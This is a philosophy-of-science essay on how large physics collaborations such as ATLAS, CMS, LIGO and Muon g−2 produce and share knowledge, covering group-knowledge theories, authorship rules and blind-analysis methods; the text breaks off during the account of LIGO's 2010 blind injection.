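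Against this, Uygun Tunç imagines a dark age in which nobody alive understands cosmology but every scientific paper survives in a library. The papers would be valuable because people could eventually learn from them that the universe is expanding, but she argues that nobody would know it until then. I think most people would agree with her about the library, but Giere can agree too. He accepted that individual scientists can know the final result in the ordinary sense, even though they could not have produced it alone. But this brings back Hardwig's problem, since D's way of knowing p isn't ordinary.

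The philosopher Orestis Palermos also believes that groups can know things, but he sets a stricter condition. The members must interact continuously and reciprocally, so that they form a system with properties that we couldn't get by adding up their separate contributions. This excludes Bird's physicist and mathematician, who never speak to each other. It also excludes much of the work behind the Higgs mass measurement. CMS calibrated its photons with the Z mass from LEP, and nothing CMS does can affect those earlier measurements. On Palermos's account, the LEP teams would therefore be outside the system that knows the Higgs mass, and their result would be an outside input to it.

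Uygun Tunç accepts that a collaboration has abilities that none of its members has, but she thinks the members' skills and the way they organise their work fully explain those abilities. She also thinks the research process produces evidence rather than a belief, and that people form beliefs when they look at the evidence.

*Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (Pritchard, 2022) distinguishes three grades of social involvement in scientific knowledge. Suppose a scientist gets a calibration reading from a colleague whose credentials and record she knows, and she would notice an obvious error. Her knowledge is then "socially facilitated", meaning that it is her own although he helped her get it. Now suppose the two have worked together for years, constantly adjusting to each other, until she uses his judgement almost as fluently as her own memory. Pritchard thinks the colleague's thinking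 can then become part of her cognitive process. He calls the resulting knowledge "socially extended", but it still belongs to her. Only the third grade, "distributed knowledge", belongs to the group and to no individual in it. Pritchard's use of this term is much stronger than the logicians' because it requires a group that has beliefs.

Pritchard argues that anyone who thinks they have found a case of the third grade must show why the first two can't explain it, though he doesn't claim that the third never occurs. This seems a fair demand for the Higgs result, and I don't think the meetings Knorr Cetina describes satisfy it. People learn from each other in meetings, as we would expect if the members themselves held the knowledge. The first grade probably covers most of a collaboration with thousands of members, since few of them can know each other well enough for the second.

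### Can a community know what everyone has forgotten?

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird defends group knowledge by considering what knowledge does. Bird draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that the division of labour binds people into a social whole by making them depend on each other. On Bird's account, such a whole can know things if it produces claims, has ways of filtering out false ones, and uses the claims in its actions or further thinking. The claim must also be true and accessible to the relevant members, according to Povich's summary in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. ATLAS easily meets the first three conditions, since it publishes papers, reviews them internally and uses old results, such as the joint Higgs mass, in new work.

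The controversial part of Bird's view concerns two dead scientists whose discoveries no living person knows. Dr Q never published hers, so it is lost. Dr N published hers in a reputable journal, but everyone forgot it after she died. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows Dr N's discovery, because its members could look it up.

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on group belief, objects that the community cannot have known Dr N's finding, because it is rational to act on what one knows. A group can act only through its members, and none of them remembers the finding. If they approved a drug that is safe only because the finding is true, their decision would be lucky rather than rational.

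Povich replies that Lackey confuses acting on knowledge with merely acting in accordance with it. An individual who knows something can also do the right thing for an unrelated reason, and we don't conclude that she never knew it. For the community to act on Dr N's finding, her paper would have to influence the decision. Povich describes how that might happen without anyone being aware of the finding. A reliable automated system searches old papers for sound results and passes them to a second system, which recommends a drug. A member of the community then clicks "approve".

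This answers the objection as Lackey put it, but much of its plausibility comes from the machinery, which most forgotten papers lack. Lackey thinks the community is only in a position to know, like a person with an unopened letter on her desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. Povich compares the paper to a memory that someone isn't currently recalling. I think the better comparison depends on how reliably people could find the paper when they needed it. A well-indexed result in a database is quite like a memory, but a badly labelled file on a retired physicist's computer is more like the letter, though harder to find because nobody knows where to look. Koscholke gives another example of a group that knows something no member believes, and he too argues that the group is more than just in a position to know.

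Lackey also asks what happens if scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's finding. The community would then believe one thing while supposedly knowing the contrary. If the new belief cancels the knowledge, then scientific communities know much less than we thought, since scientists often disagree. Povich suggests that the knowledge could instead cancel the justification for the new belief, because searching the literature is a reliable method and would have turned up the paper. If there is also published evidence against the finding, he allows that the finding and that evidence might cancel each other. He admits that social knowledge may then be scarcer, but thinks that any plausible theory will have this consequence. I think he is probably right, and the consequence doesn't seem very damaging to me.

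A harder problem for Bird is saying who belongs to the group that knows. He treats the wider scientific community as a single entity, and Uygun Tunç argues that this leaves him no way to exclude contributors who died long ago. Isaac Newton, for example, probably belongs to the group that knows the Higgs mass if that group includes everyone whose work we still use.

### Agreeing on what to publish

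Groups also adopt views by agreement. A jury may have to ignore hearsay, even when it comes from a reliable source and convinces every juror that the defendant caused an accident. All the jurors then know something that the jury doesn't, because the jury has to follow stricter rules of evidence. Kallestrup takes this kind of case from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt.

A scientist's private belief can differ from what the collaboration claims. A physicist in CMS might have been privately certain in July 2012 that the new particle was the Higgs boson, but the collaboration claimed only "a new boson" in the title of its paper. This fits well with Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief, in which a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, and a member can be party to that commitment while having private doubts or stronger opinions. K. Brad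 Wray prefers to say that a group accepts a claim, because beliefs are involuntary and groups can choose their views.

Neither proposal does much to show that a collaboration knows its result. Uygun Tunç points out that agreeing to publish is a separate process from gathering the evidence, and at CERN it has its own committees. In principle, a collaboration could agree in advance to announce a discovery however the data turned out. Its members would then be jointly committed to the claim, but their commitment would not be evidence for it. Joint commitment does explain why we can hold a collaboration responsible for a false paper. Uygun Tunç would hold it responsible without attributing a mind to it, just as the law treats a company as a person for some purposes.

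Wray also argues against extending one scientist's thinking to include another's. When someone on a team fabricates data, the colleagues insist that only that person is to blame. Wray takes this to show that responsibility was individual from the start, even if nobody had said so. Pritchard replies that socially extended knowledge still belongs to an individual, so the objection doesn't undermine it, but he thinks it is a real problem for the view that groups themselves can know things. I find the objection less convincing, because people whose names are on a fraudulent paper have an obvious interest in saying that somebody else was responsible, and a company's directors might say the same about a rogue trader.

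### Evidence in other people's hands

In *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, Miller argues that some knowledge belongs to a community, without supposing that the community has a mind of its own. In his view, individuals can know things, but sometimes only because others in their community have good enough evidence. He compares knowledge to a language, which each speaker can use but nobody could keep going alone.

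His main example is the eclipse expedition of 1919. Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of stars near the eclipsed Sun supported Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's. Miller follows historians who hold that Eddington threw out 18 photographic plates without a scientific reason, and that with those plates the data favoured Newton. The historian Daniel Kennefick disputes this, but Miller's argument doesn't depend on who is right. In the example, Hyde lives in a world where Eddington fudged the data, and Jekyll lives in one where the expedition did everything properly. Both read the same headline and come to believe that Einstein was right.

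Jekyll and Hyde both have a true belief, and both have the same evidence, a newspaper. Miller says that Jekyll knows and Hyde doesn't. Nothing that either of them has can explain the difference, so Jekyll's belief must amount to knowledge because of the evidence that Eddington's team has, which Jekyll has never seen.

Someone might deny that Jekyll knows, since he would have believed the headline even if Eddington had cheated. Miller replies that many of our beliefs are like this. He cites a survey of about 3,200 scientists in which 0.3% admitted to falsifying data but 15.5% had dropped data points on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. If so many scientists have mishandled data, there must be others who did the work properly but would have made the same claims without good evidence. Denying that Jekyll knows would therefore mean denying that we know much of what we learn from experts.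 I think this is a strong reason not to deny it, though some philosophers would accept that consequence.

Other critics try to show that Jekyll himself has better evidence. Elizabeth Fricker argues that scientists know plenty about their colleagues' competence and the norms they follow. Miller answers that Eddington had an excellent reputation in both worlds. The president of the Royal Society said at the time that the audience could hardly weigh the figures, and he relied on the fact that Eddington and the Astronomer Royal had studied them. Jonathan Adler suggests that people collect further confirmations over time. But several newspapers may be repeating one source, and Miller adds that some experiments, such as those that detect elementary particles, cost too much to repeat.

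This last point fits the Higgs boson rather badly. Two collaborations found it with separate detectors, and both have measured it again with new data. A reader who is aware of this has evidence that would probably have looked different if the particle did not exist. Miller's argument works better for the details. Someone who relies on one correction in the CMS calibration would have the same evidence whether the calibrators had done it well or badly, and so depends, like Jekyll, on evidence that other people hold.

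### Made together and known individually

Uygun Tunç responds to Hardwig's dilemma by distinguishing between producing knowledge and possessing it. Like Giere, she holds that the whole system produces the result, but she argues that individuals can know it without each having the whole justification. She thinks the alternatives, that the group itself knows the result or that nobody does, both lead to the absurd conclusion that no human being learns anything from our most successful experiments.

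She states four conditions under which a scientist knows a result as an expert and not just on someone's word:

1. The collaboration's research process is a reliable way to produce evidence for the claim.
2. The scientist can see how that evidence supports the claim.
3. A reliable process of criticism checks the research, and she can learn its outcome, or at least whether anyone has found a serious problem.
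4. She makes a significant contribution to that criticism, using her own judgement.

An ATLAS physicist who understands the bump in the photon data meets the second condition. The third covers the internal reviews and the comparison with CMS. She may also meet the fourth if she has cross-checked part of the analysis, although she could never have checked the rest. A technician who installed cables and can't follow the argument would know about the Higgs boson only by being told. An outside physicist can qualify by finding a possible error in the published evidence or helping to assess it.

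The account matches how physicists talk and credits them with understanding the evidence. I have two doubts about it, the first of which concerns the fourth condition. Suppose two physicists have read the same papers and understand the Higgs evidence equally well, but one once reviewed a muon correction for ATLAS and the other works on something else. Uygun Tunç would say that the first knows as an expert and the second only by testimony. But the first would learn very little about photons from reviewing a muon correction. The review earns her a share of the credit, but it isn't clear why it should improve her justification for the rest.

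My other doubt is about the third condition. The physicist learns from the reviewers that they found no serious problem. She has to rely on their word for most of the detector, which looks a lot like the vicarious knowledge that Uygun Tunç wanted to avoid. Uygun Tunç answers that the criticism only has to be reliable in fact, with its outcome available, and that no member needs to judge every part of it. That may be the best answer anyone can give. It makes the physicist's knowledge depend on whether internal review really catches errors, which we could investigate by looking at its record.

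### If the calibration expert died

Suppose that only one of CMS's calibrators fully understood the radiation-damage calculation behind the 2026 Higgs mass measurement, and that she died the day after the paper came out. The paper and the code survive. Neither Knorr Cetina nor any of the philosophers above discusses this case, but we can work out what most of their accounts imply.

| Account | What happens to knowledge of the Higgs mass |
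|---|---|
| Knorr Cetina | The experiment still knows it, provided the members keep working and talking. |
| Giere | The experiment has still shown what the mass is, and anyone can read the paper. |
| Bird | The scientific community still knows it, because the paper is accessible and in use. |
| Palermos | The expert leaves the system. The others still know if they remain closely enough connected. |
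| Pritchard | Her colleagues keep what they learned from her. Anyone whose own thinking had come to include hers can learn nothing new that way. |
| Gilbert and Wray | The surviving members still stand by the published value. |

Hardwig's first option leads to the same reassuring answer. D used to know that C knows the energies are right, and now knows that C knew it, just as we keep what our teachers told us after they die. His second option is harder to defend. It was attractive because the community has all the evidence, but if the expert never wrote part of it down, the community no longer has all of it.

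This problem is worse for Miller. If a newspaper reader's belief about the Higgs boson amounts to knowledge only because the expert holds the evidence, then the reader could lose that knowledge when the expert dies, even if the two never met. Miller could avoid this by counting the surviving notes and code as evidence that the community still has, or by requiring only that somebody had the evidence when the reader formed the belief. The second option seems more sensible because it also covers experts who forget the evidence.

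A group may lose distributed knowledge, in the logicians' sense, when a member leaves, because she may be the only one who can rule out some possibility, such as an energy scale that is 0.1% too high. But if her colleagues know from her that the scale is right, they can rule out that error too, and the group keeps the knowledge after she leaves. So the logic can't settle whether people can know things by taking each other's word. We have to decide that before we can list which possibilities each member can rule out.

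On Uygun Tunç's account, the surviving physicists still know the mass, because the research and the criticism were reliable and nobody has found a problem. But suppose another experiment published a mass incompatible with theirs, and physicists suspected an error in the radiation calculation. The direct check with muons would give CMS some protection. If that check wasn't precise enough, somebody would have to reconstruct the dead woman's reasoning from her code. Until that was done, the surviving physicists couldn't say whether the objection was correct, and they might no longer be entitled to say that they knew the mass.

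## Why do members trust work they cannot check?

On Hardwig's account, CMS's photon calibrators were relying on their colleagues' competence and character when they took the muon group's numbers on trust. In a laboratory of ten people, everyone can form an opinion of everyone else. But a physicist in ATLAS has thousands of colleagues and will never meet most of them, so she needs some other reason to trust a stranger's work. The collaboration's authorship rules give her a few reasons, and what other members tell her probably gives her more.

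### How a physicist becomes an author

Joining a collaboration doesn't make someone an author, and thousands of ATLAS members are not on its author list. A newcomer must first complete a qualification task, which was always technical or service work when ATLAS (2020) described its practices to a working group on recognition. ATLAS has since revised the policy, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025), so some details may differ now. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* lists tasks such as processing signals from one of the calorimeters and converting descriptions of a new tracking detector into engineering drawings. The project leader for that area has to approve the details of the task.

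A member who sees a stranger's name on the author list can infer that the stranger once did a job the experiment needed, supervised by someone who understood it. This is decent evidence that the stranger will do unglamorous work, but only weak evidence of skill at anything else. For example, a physicist who qualified for authorship by improving a calorimeter's electronics may never have fitted a background curve.

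To become an author, a CMS member needs at least a year in the collaboration and six months of service work, according to CMS's *Authorship*. For physicists and engineers, somebody must also have paid the fee towards running costs. The member then becomes an author automatically unless his team leader objects. Colleagues learn nothing about him from the fee, but they have at least a year to find out what he is like, and the team leader, who presumably knows him best, can keep his name off.

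LIGO's rule is mainly about time. In its bylaws, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) defines a member's work contribution as

work contribution = research hours per week × fraction spent on LIGO ÷ 35

An author needs a contribution of at least 0.2, which is seven hours a week averaged over a year, and must give LIGO at least half of their research effort. For a lecturer with 14 hours a week for research, both requirements come to seven hours. A lecturer with only ten hours would have to spend 70% of them on LIGO, and a full-time researcher would have to spend 17.5 hours. Members can ask for an exemption from the 0.2 threshold for reasons such as parental leave.

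Anyone who gives half their research to LIGO has tied their reputation to it. They have reason to be careful, because a false detection would hurt them badly, but they also have reason to want a detection. Colleagues can therefore learn more about a member's commitment than about their judgement from the rule requiring this share of their research.

The obligations continue after a person qualifies. Each LIGO group must spend a minimum share of its work on operations and infrastructure, and it reports every year on whether it did what it promised. If a group's agreement stays unsigned for two consecutive cycles because the group hasn't done its promised work, its membership expires and its members immediately lose authorship. ATLAS gives conference talks only to members who have done a minimum amount of technical work in the previous three years. These rules give an analyst some reason to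 believe that people are still maintaining the calibrations she uses and would lose something by neglecting them.

LIGO's groups also have to share their data, software, results and hardware designs with the whole collaboration. Most members will never read a colleague's code, but the colleague can't be sure that nobody will. The Council, which governs the collaboration, can expel a member by a two-thirds vote for serious violations of its rules, and the expelled member loses all further right to authorship. This would probably end many young physicists' careers in the field. The threat gives members a reason to expect honesty even from colleagues they know nothing about, though it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

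### Staying on the list and leaving it

Members who leave ATLAS remain on the author list for a year. LIGO revises its list every February and August, and the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2018) calculated that a new member would wait 8 to 14 months to appear on it, while someone who left would stay on it for 12 to 18 months. Keeping former members on the list is fair to people who built something that still produces data after they have gone, and it encourages members to finish work whose benefits will come late. But it also means some people sign papers that nobody had started writing when they left.

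A LIGO member may ask to leave their name off a particular paper. The collaboration does not take this as disagreement with the paper unless the member says so. CMS also lets people opt out, and draft rules from the Virgo Collaboration (2017) required only an email to do so.

Members who doubt a result do not always withdraw their names from the paper, because staying on the author list takes no effort and leaving it means losing a publication. A name is therefore poor evidence that its owner has read the paper, let alone believes it. Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, which discusses their plans for a new network of telescopes. They warn that a collaboration that enforces consensus from the top may appear to agree when its members do not.

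### Five thousand names in alphabetical order

*Fractional Authorship in Nuclear Physics* (Pritychenko, 2015) reports that the joint ATLAS and CMS paper on the Higgs mass in 2015 had 5,154 authors, a record for a research paper. In many fields, the first author is the person who did most of the work. ATLAS and CMS list everyone alphabetically, so a reader can't tell from the list who ran the final fit and who built part of the magnet.

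Large groups commonly list authors alphabetically. Thelwall (2019), in *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, measured how often each author's name came alphabetically before the next. About half of neighbouring pairs would be in order in a random list, but at least 84% were in papers from the 19 largest consortia. Thelwall concluded that research evaluators could not identify what any individual had contributed to papers with huge alphabetical author lists in physics and astronomy.

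ATLAS defends the practice by pointing out that a result depends on everyone from the people who install the detector to those who write the paper, and it regards all its members as "equal shareholders of the data". In 2019 it set up a group to consider letting members publish some technical papers that used ATLAS's simulations and software under fewer names. The group advised against this because it worried that people would develop short-term tools to get such papers and neglect the slow and sometimes tedious work of calibration.

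Listing authors alphabetically is fair, but a better argument for it is that analysts need good people to choose to do the calibrations they rely on. If the credit went to whoever made the final plot, ambitious physicists would compete to make plots, and the calibrations might get worse without anyone outside the calibration group noticing. Equal billing hasn't solved the problem, though. CMS admitted to the working group on recognition that technical work has lower standing than work closer to the physics, and said that the name "service work" reflects this.

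A long author list may also include people who contributed almost nothing. Rossi, Strumia and Torre (2019) tested for this in *Bibliometrics for collaboration works*. A collaboration's total citations should grow in proportion to its number of authors if members of large and small collaborations contribute equally on average, and more slowly if many people in large collaborations sign without contributing. They found roughly proportional growth, using a database that lists 5,965 collaborations in fundamental physics.

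That is some evidence against widespread free riding, but citations only measure how much attention a paper receives. Only ATLAS and CMS could have discovered the Higgs boson at the collider, so other physicists would have had to cite them no matter how many free riders the two collaborations had.

An outside scientist whom ATLAS consults about unpublished results doesn't become an author of the resulting paper, even after making a significant contribution, although ATLAS may thank them in it. Members sign the paper even if they did nothing for it in particular. A reader can therefore infer from ATLAS authorship that someone has earned a place in the collaboration, but very little about their part in a given result.

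### How members find out whom to trust

The ATLAS collaboration keeps a database of the roles each member has held, and the internal notes behind its papers describe what each analyst did. Any member can consult these records, so a physicist who receives a correction from a stranger can check how long that person has worked on muons. Senior physicists also use the records when they write letters of reference.

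A physicist deciding whether to trust a colleague's work will probably ask someone else about it. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina describes how physicists exchange technical gossip, in which a remark about a piece of equipment or an analysis is often also a judgement of the people behind it. Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN for *What Does It Mean to Be an Author?* (2006) and found that they learned little about each other from author lists. They relied instead on their experience of working together, their impressions from meetings, and the opinions of people they already trusted.

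Gossip can carry information between specialties. A photon expert can't judge the muon group's work, but she may know one muon expert well from working shifts together. That one contact is enough if he can tell which of his colleagues do careful work. Galison and colleagues report that a study of more than 20,000 emails on a major particle physics collaboration's internal mailing lists found many smaller communities within a fairly dense network. The network was also less hierarchical than most, so news of a bad calibration might reach the people affected without going through management, though physicists may be more candid in person than on a mailing list.

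Appointments make some of these reputations official. ATLAS invites the whole collaboration to nominate its main physics conveners, who lead working groups, and a search committee makes the choice. Being chosen to give a conference talk is another mark of esteem, and ATLAS ranks candidates partly by their technical work and by nominations from project leaders. CMS has also awarded a prize for sustained work on the energy calibration of its crystal calorimeter. Other members can learn more from such a prize about whose energy measurements to trust than they can from joint papers.

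These signals can also mislead. In an ATLAS survey, members were reasonably satisfied with how openly the collaboration filled elected positions, but less satisfied with the process for some junior positions, such as subgroup leader, where individuals make the choice. CMS suggested asking physicists whether they thought appointments favoured the vocal and the well-known. Gossip has a similar bias, because quiet people generate less of it. One person's opinion can also sound like a consensus after five others have repeated it.

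Outsiders have a harder time judging members' work. Herten (2008), in *Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)*, acknowledged that hiring committees could no longer judge an experimental particle physicist mainly by a list of publications. The commission, part of an international physics union, suggested that each paper might have a public web page showing who had done what. In 2020, ATLAS and CMS both still opposed publishing their internal analysis notes. CMS feared exposing its ideas to competitors and its mistakes to everyone, and both thought the notes would draw attention to analysts at the expense of other members.

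A good reputation can also stop people from checking. In 1999, a team of 15 at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced the discovery of elements 116 and 118. One member, Victor Ninov, had already helped discover several heavy elements in Germany. According to Pritychenko, a single person analysed the data and none of the 14 co-authors double-checked the findings. When other researchers failed to reproduce the result, the laboratory reanalysed the original data and found that Ninov had fabricated the evidence. In such a small team, his colleagues could have known him far better than most ATLAS members know each other, and at least some of them could presumably have checked the data. But the team had no rule that someone must do so, such as the internal review that ATLAS and CMS require.

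### The medical editors' four criteria

Medicine has stricter rules about authorship, partly because of a history of eminent doctors signing papers that others had written. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to meet all four of its criteria. Most signatories of an ATLAS or CMS paper did not work on that particular analysis and would fall well short of these criteria.

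| ICMJE criterion | Typical member who did not work on the analysis |
|---|---|
| Contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to its data, analysis or interpretation | Probably meets it, through work on the detector, software or calibration |
| Draft the paper or critically revise its intellectual content | Usually does not, though everyone may comment on the draft |
| Approve the final version | Approves it only by not objecting |
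| Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work | Can agree, but would need other people's help to keep the promise |

Thousands of people can't all literally meet the second criterion. If each of the 5,154 people listed as authors on the 2015 paper had taken a ten-minute turn revising it, the work would have taken 859 hours, or about five months full-time. PLOS, a scientific publisher that follows the committee's recommendations, adds that collecting data is not enough by itself to make someone an author. This would exclude many of the people who keep the detectors running.

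The fourth criterion defines accountability as making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and resolved". Authors need not resolve the questions themselves. A silicon expert who receives a complaint about the background curve can pass it to the right convener and insist on an answer. Only an agent who can accept responsibility can do this, and the committee gives the lack of such responsibility as a reason for not listing AI systems as authors.

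Medical Journals Sweden's *Authorship policy* sets a standard that suits big science better. Each author should be able to take responsibility for specific portions of the article and identify which co-authors are accountable for the rest. A physicist who built part of the calorimeter could answer for that part, and she could probably use the internal database to find someone to answer for most of the others. Former members who have forgotten the details would find this standard harder to meet, as would those who signed without contributing to that result.

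### Who answers for the whole paper?

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg argue in *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* (2017) that even if every part of a paper has someone who can defend it, there may be nobody who can answer for the whole. They define radically collaborative research as work by many people with different expertise, often in different places, whom no one person can fully supervise. Each specialist has to make judgements that the method doesn't settle, such as how much evidence is enough and which kind of error would be worse. These choices depend partly on values, and different people may make them differently. In a large collaboration, no author may be able to reconstruct all these choices, let alone justify the combination.

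Experts' separate judgments can make a result's published uncertainty too large or too small without anyone choosing that outcome. In the 2015 combination of Higgs mass measurements, the statistical uncertainty was 0.21 GeV and the systematic uncertainty 0.11 GeV, for a total of 0.24 GeV. If every expert who estimated a systematic uncertainty had doubled it to be safe, the total would have been about √(0.21² + 0.22²), or 0.30 GeV. Each expert could have given sensible reasons for being cautious, but nobody would have decided to make the result as a whole 25% less precise. If their estimates had all been slightly too low, the published uncertainty would have been too small.

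One reply is that the collaboration itself can be accountable, as Uygun Tunç proposed for false papers. LIGO's publication policy goes quite far in this direction. If a paper has a corresponding author, whom readers contact with questions, the policy is to list "LSC spokesperson" without a personal name. The office continues when its holder changes. Below the spokesperson, each group's leaders are responsible for what their group has promised. The spokesperson resolves disputes between a paper's reviewers and authors, and may put them to a vote of the Council. An organisation with these powers can order a new analysis, correct a paper and expel a member who cheats, which is more than most individual authors could do.

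This reply works well for ordinary errors. If someone finds a mistake in the calibration, the spokesperson doesn't need to understand it, as long as he can find someone who does. But if the only expert has died, like the imagined CMS calibrator, the spokesperson can apologise for the mistake but can't explain it. So even with an accountable spokesperson, a collaboration still needs someone who understands each part.

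The problem Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg describe is harder to fix, because it can arise even when no part contains a mistake. A collaboration can reduce it by agreeing on common standards for estimating uncertainties, and its reviewers can ask whether the total looks reasonable. But each estimate will still involve some judgement, and since nobody chose the overall balance of caution and boldness, the spokesperson can't justify that balance and can only defend the procedure that produced it.

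### The dispute over Russian institutes

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider had to decide how to list their Russian and Belarusian institutes. Some members, especially Ukrainians, did not want to publish alongside institutes whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others thought it wrong to remove colleagues, or their institutes, from papers that drew on years of their work. Meanwhile, the collaborations posted new results online under the collaboration's name alone and delayed journal publication. In 2023 they compromised by keeping the Russian physicists as authors but replacing the name of their institute with a statement that it was covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN.

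The dispute concerned the author lists, not the accuracy of the measurements. While the lists were missing, physicists could still read the papers and use the numbers because they trusted ATLAS or CMS as a whole. Members needed the lists for other purposes, including credit, and to settle them they had to agree on whom they were willing to appear beside. The right to withdraw one's name was little help. A Ukrainian physicist could have taken her name off every paper, but she would have lost the credit for her work and the Russian institutes would still have been listed.

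## How do blind analysis and independent teams catch errors?

Even physicists with a reputation for honesty and skill tend to find the answer they expect. Large collaborations therefore hide results from the people who produce them. They also have separate teams do the same work without talking to each other.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how an analyst can bias a result by comparing it with accepted theory or earlier experiments. If the result disagrees with them, she looks for a bug and will probably find one. She keeps searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable, then stops, whether or not any bugs remain.

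Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10.3, but everyone believes it is 10.0. An analyst's program contains two mistakes, one that adds 0.3 and one that subtracts 0.3. They cancel, so she first gets 10.3, the correct value. Because this disagrees with the accepted value, she looks for mistakes, finds the one that adds 0.3 and corrects it. Now she gets 10.0 and stops looking. She has acted honestly and fixed a real mistake, but her answer is now wrong, and the next analyst will have one more reason to expect 10.0.

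*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* gives two signs, though not proof, that this happens. The first is that the Particle Data Group, which collects and averages measurements of particle properties, has found that some values moved a long way over the years but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. This is partly because each new average includes the old data. The second is that measurements from LEP and from the SLC, a collider in California, agreed with each other and with theory more closely than expected from their stated uncertainties. Overestimated uncertainties would have produced the same pattern.

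*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) doubts that bias is a real problem. It examines historical graphs of four quantities and finds that the big jumps came with big improvements in accuracy, when experimenters switched to a new technique. A flaw in the old technique would explain such a jump without any bias. The paper also argues that blinding can hinder the search for systematic errors and keep people from studying unexpected events in the hidden data, and calls it overkill to accept these drawbacks for a problem that may not be real. The point about the graphs is fair, but the drawbacks depend on what the analysts hide, and some methods leave nearly all the data open to inspection.

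### Hiding the region where a signal would be

Physicists looking for a rare process can hide the few events that would decide the matter. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* takes as its example a search for a kaon, a short-lived particle, decaying into a muon and an electron. For each candidate, the physicists calculate the combined mass of the two particles and their momentum sideways to the kaon's path. A real decay would have a mass close to the kaon's and almost no sideways momentum, so it would fall inside a small box on a graph of the two quantities. The analysis then goes as follows:

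1. The analysts hide everything in a box somewhat larger than the signal region, so that they can still adjust the region's final boundaries without bias.
2. They choose their selection criteria using simulations and events outside the box.
3. They estimate how many background events should be inside.
4. They fix the whole method and open the box.

Blind analysis matters most when there are few events. If the analysts expect half a background event and can see one event in the signal region, they can probably think of a plausible reason to tighten a criterion and remove that event, or to loosen a criterion and gain another event.

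*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds two rules. If the analysts used some early data to design the method, they must leave those data out of the final result. The collaboration must also agree to accept whatever result it finds after unblinding, without changing any step of the analysis. The second rule is hard to keep if somebody discovers a bug after unblinding. The sensible course is to fix the bug and admit that the analysis is no longer fully blind.

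Hiding the data where a signal should appear only works if physicists know in advance where that is. For a new particle of unknown mass, they would have to hide almost all the data.

### The muon's hidden clock

Physicists measuring a known quantity can hide the result from themselves by adding a secret number to it. Muon g−2, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, did this in two ways at once.

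A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength depends on a number, g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone in empty space. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around it raise g slightly, and physicists call half the excess, a = (g − 2)/2, the anomaly. Unknown particles would contribute too, so a gap between measurement and theory could reveal them. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven, in New York state, had found a gap that grew to about 3.5 sigma as the calculations improved, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). The Fermilab physicists therefore knew which result would cause excitement.

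They stored muons in a magnetic ring with a radius of seven metres. A muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two frequencies is

ω = a × (charge ÷ mass) × magnetic field

As the muons decay, the number of high-energy positrons (the antiparticles of electrons) reaching the detectors rises and falls at this frequency. Other members of the collaboration measured the magnetic field from the frequency at which the spins of protons in water rotate in it.

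To time the positrons, the electronics counted the ticks of a clock whose exact rate the collaboration didn't know. Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set and monitored the rate. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), which covers the first three years of data, thanks Greg Bock and Joe Lykken for doing this. An analyst could count the ticks in each oscillation but could not convert them into seconds. If the clock were off by ten parts in a million, for example, the anomaly would be off by the same proportion. That is about 80 times the final uncertainty, so nobody could have told whether the answer agreed with Brookhaven's.

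Five groups then analysed the data, each with a different secret offset built into its software. In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) describe how four groups identified individual positrons, using three different algorithms between them, while the fifth added up all the energy in the detectors. The groups produced 20 values of the frequency, averaged seven for the result and kept 13 as cross-checks. Shortly before the end, they switched to one shared secret offset, which let them compare answers with each other but not with Brookhaven's result or the theoretical prediction. The comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses, and fixing them changed those values by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze every part of the measurement and learned the clock's true rate.

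The order of these steps protected the groups from the analyst's temptation to stop at 10.0. They found the mistakes because their answers differed, and at that point nobody could know which correction would bring the anomaly closer to the value they hoped for.

The final value from all six years is a = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Statistical uncertainty contributes 98, systematic uncertainty 78, and constants that other people measured 22 (√(98² + 78² + 22²) = 127). The result is more than four times as precise as the Brookhaven measurement. Whether it conflicts with theory depends on a calculation that an international group of theorists has been working to improve.

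All five groups used the same detectors, and the hidden clock could not protect against a fault in them. Earlier analyses had contained a slow drift that nobody could fully explain. The physicists later shone lasers into the detectors and traced most of the drift to a slight drop in the detectors' response when many particles arrived. The drop was within the design limits, but it oscillated at the same frequency as the muon signal, so it affected the anomaly more than they had estimated. This effect is now one of the largest systematic uncertainties in the frequency.

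Secret offsets don't help in a search for a new particle, because a bump in the graph is still visible after it has been shifted.

### LIGO's sealed envelope

In 2010, a planted signal, called a blind injection, fooled LIGO and Virgo's analysts, who had agreed to the exercise in advance. According to LIGO's account, a few selected members could secretly add one signal, several or none, while everyone else knew only that any signal might be false. The selected members would record what they had done in an envelope that stayed sealed until the searches were complete.

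On 16 September 2010, staff at the detectors saw a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog. They alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at that part of the sky. Teams also checked whether the instruments had caused the signal.

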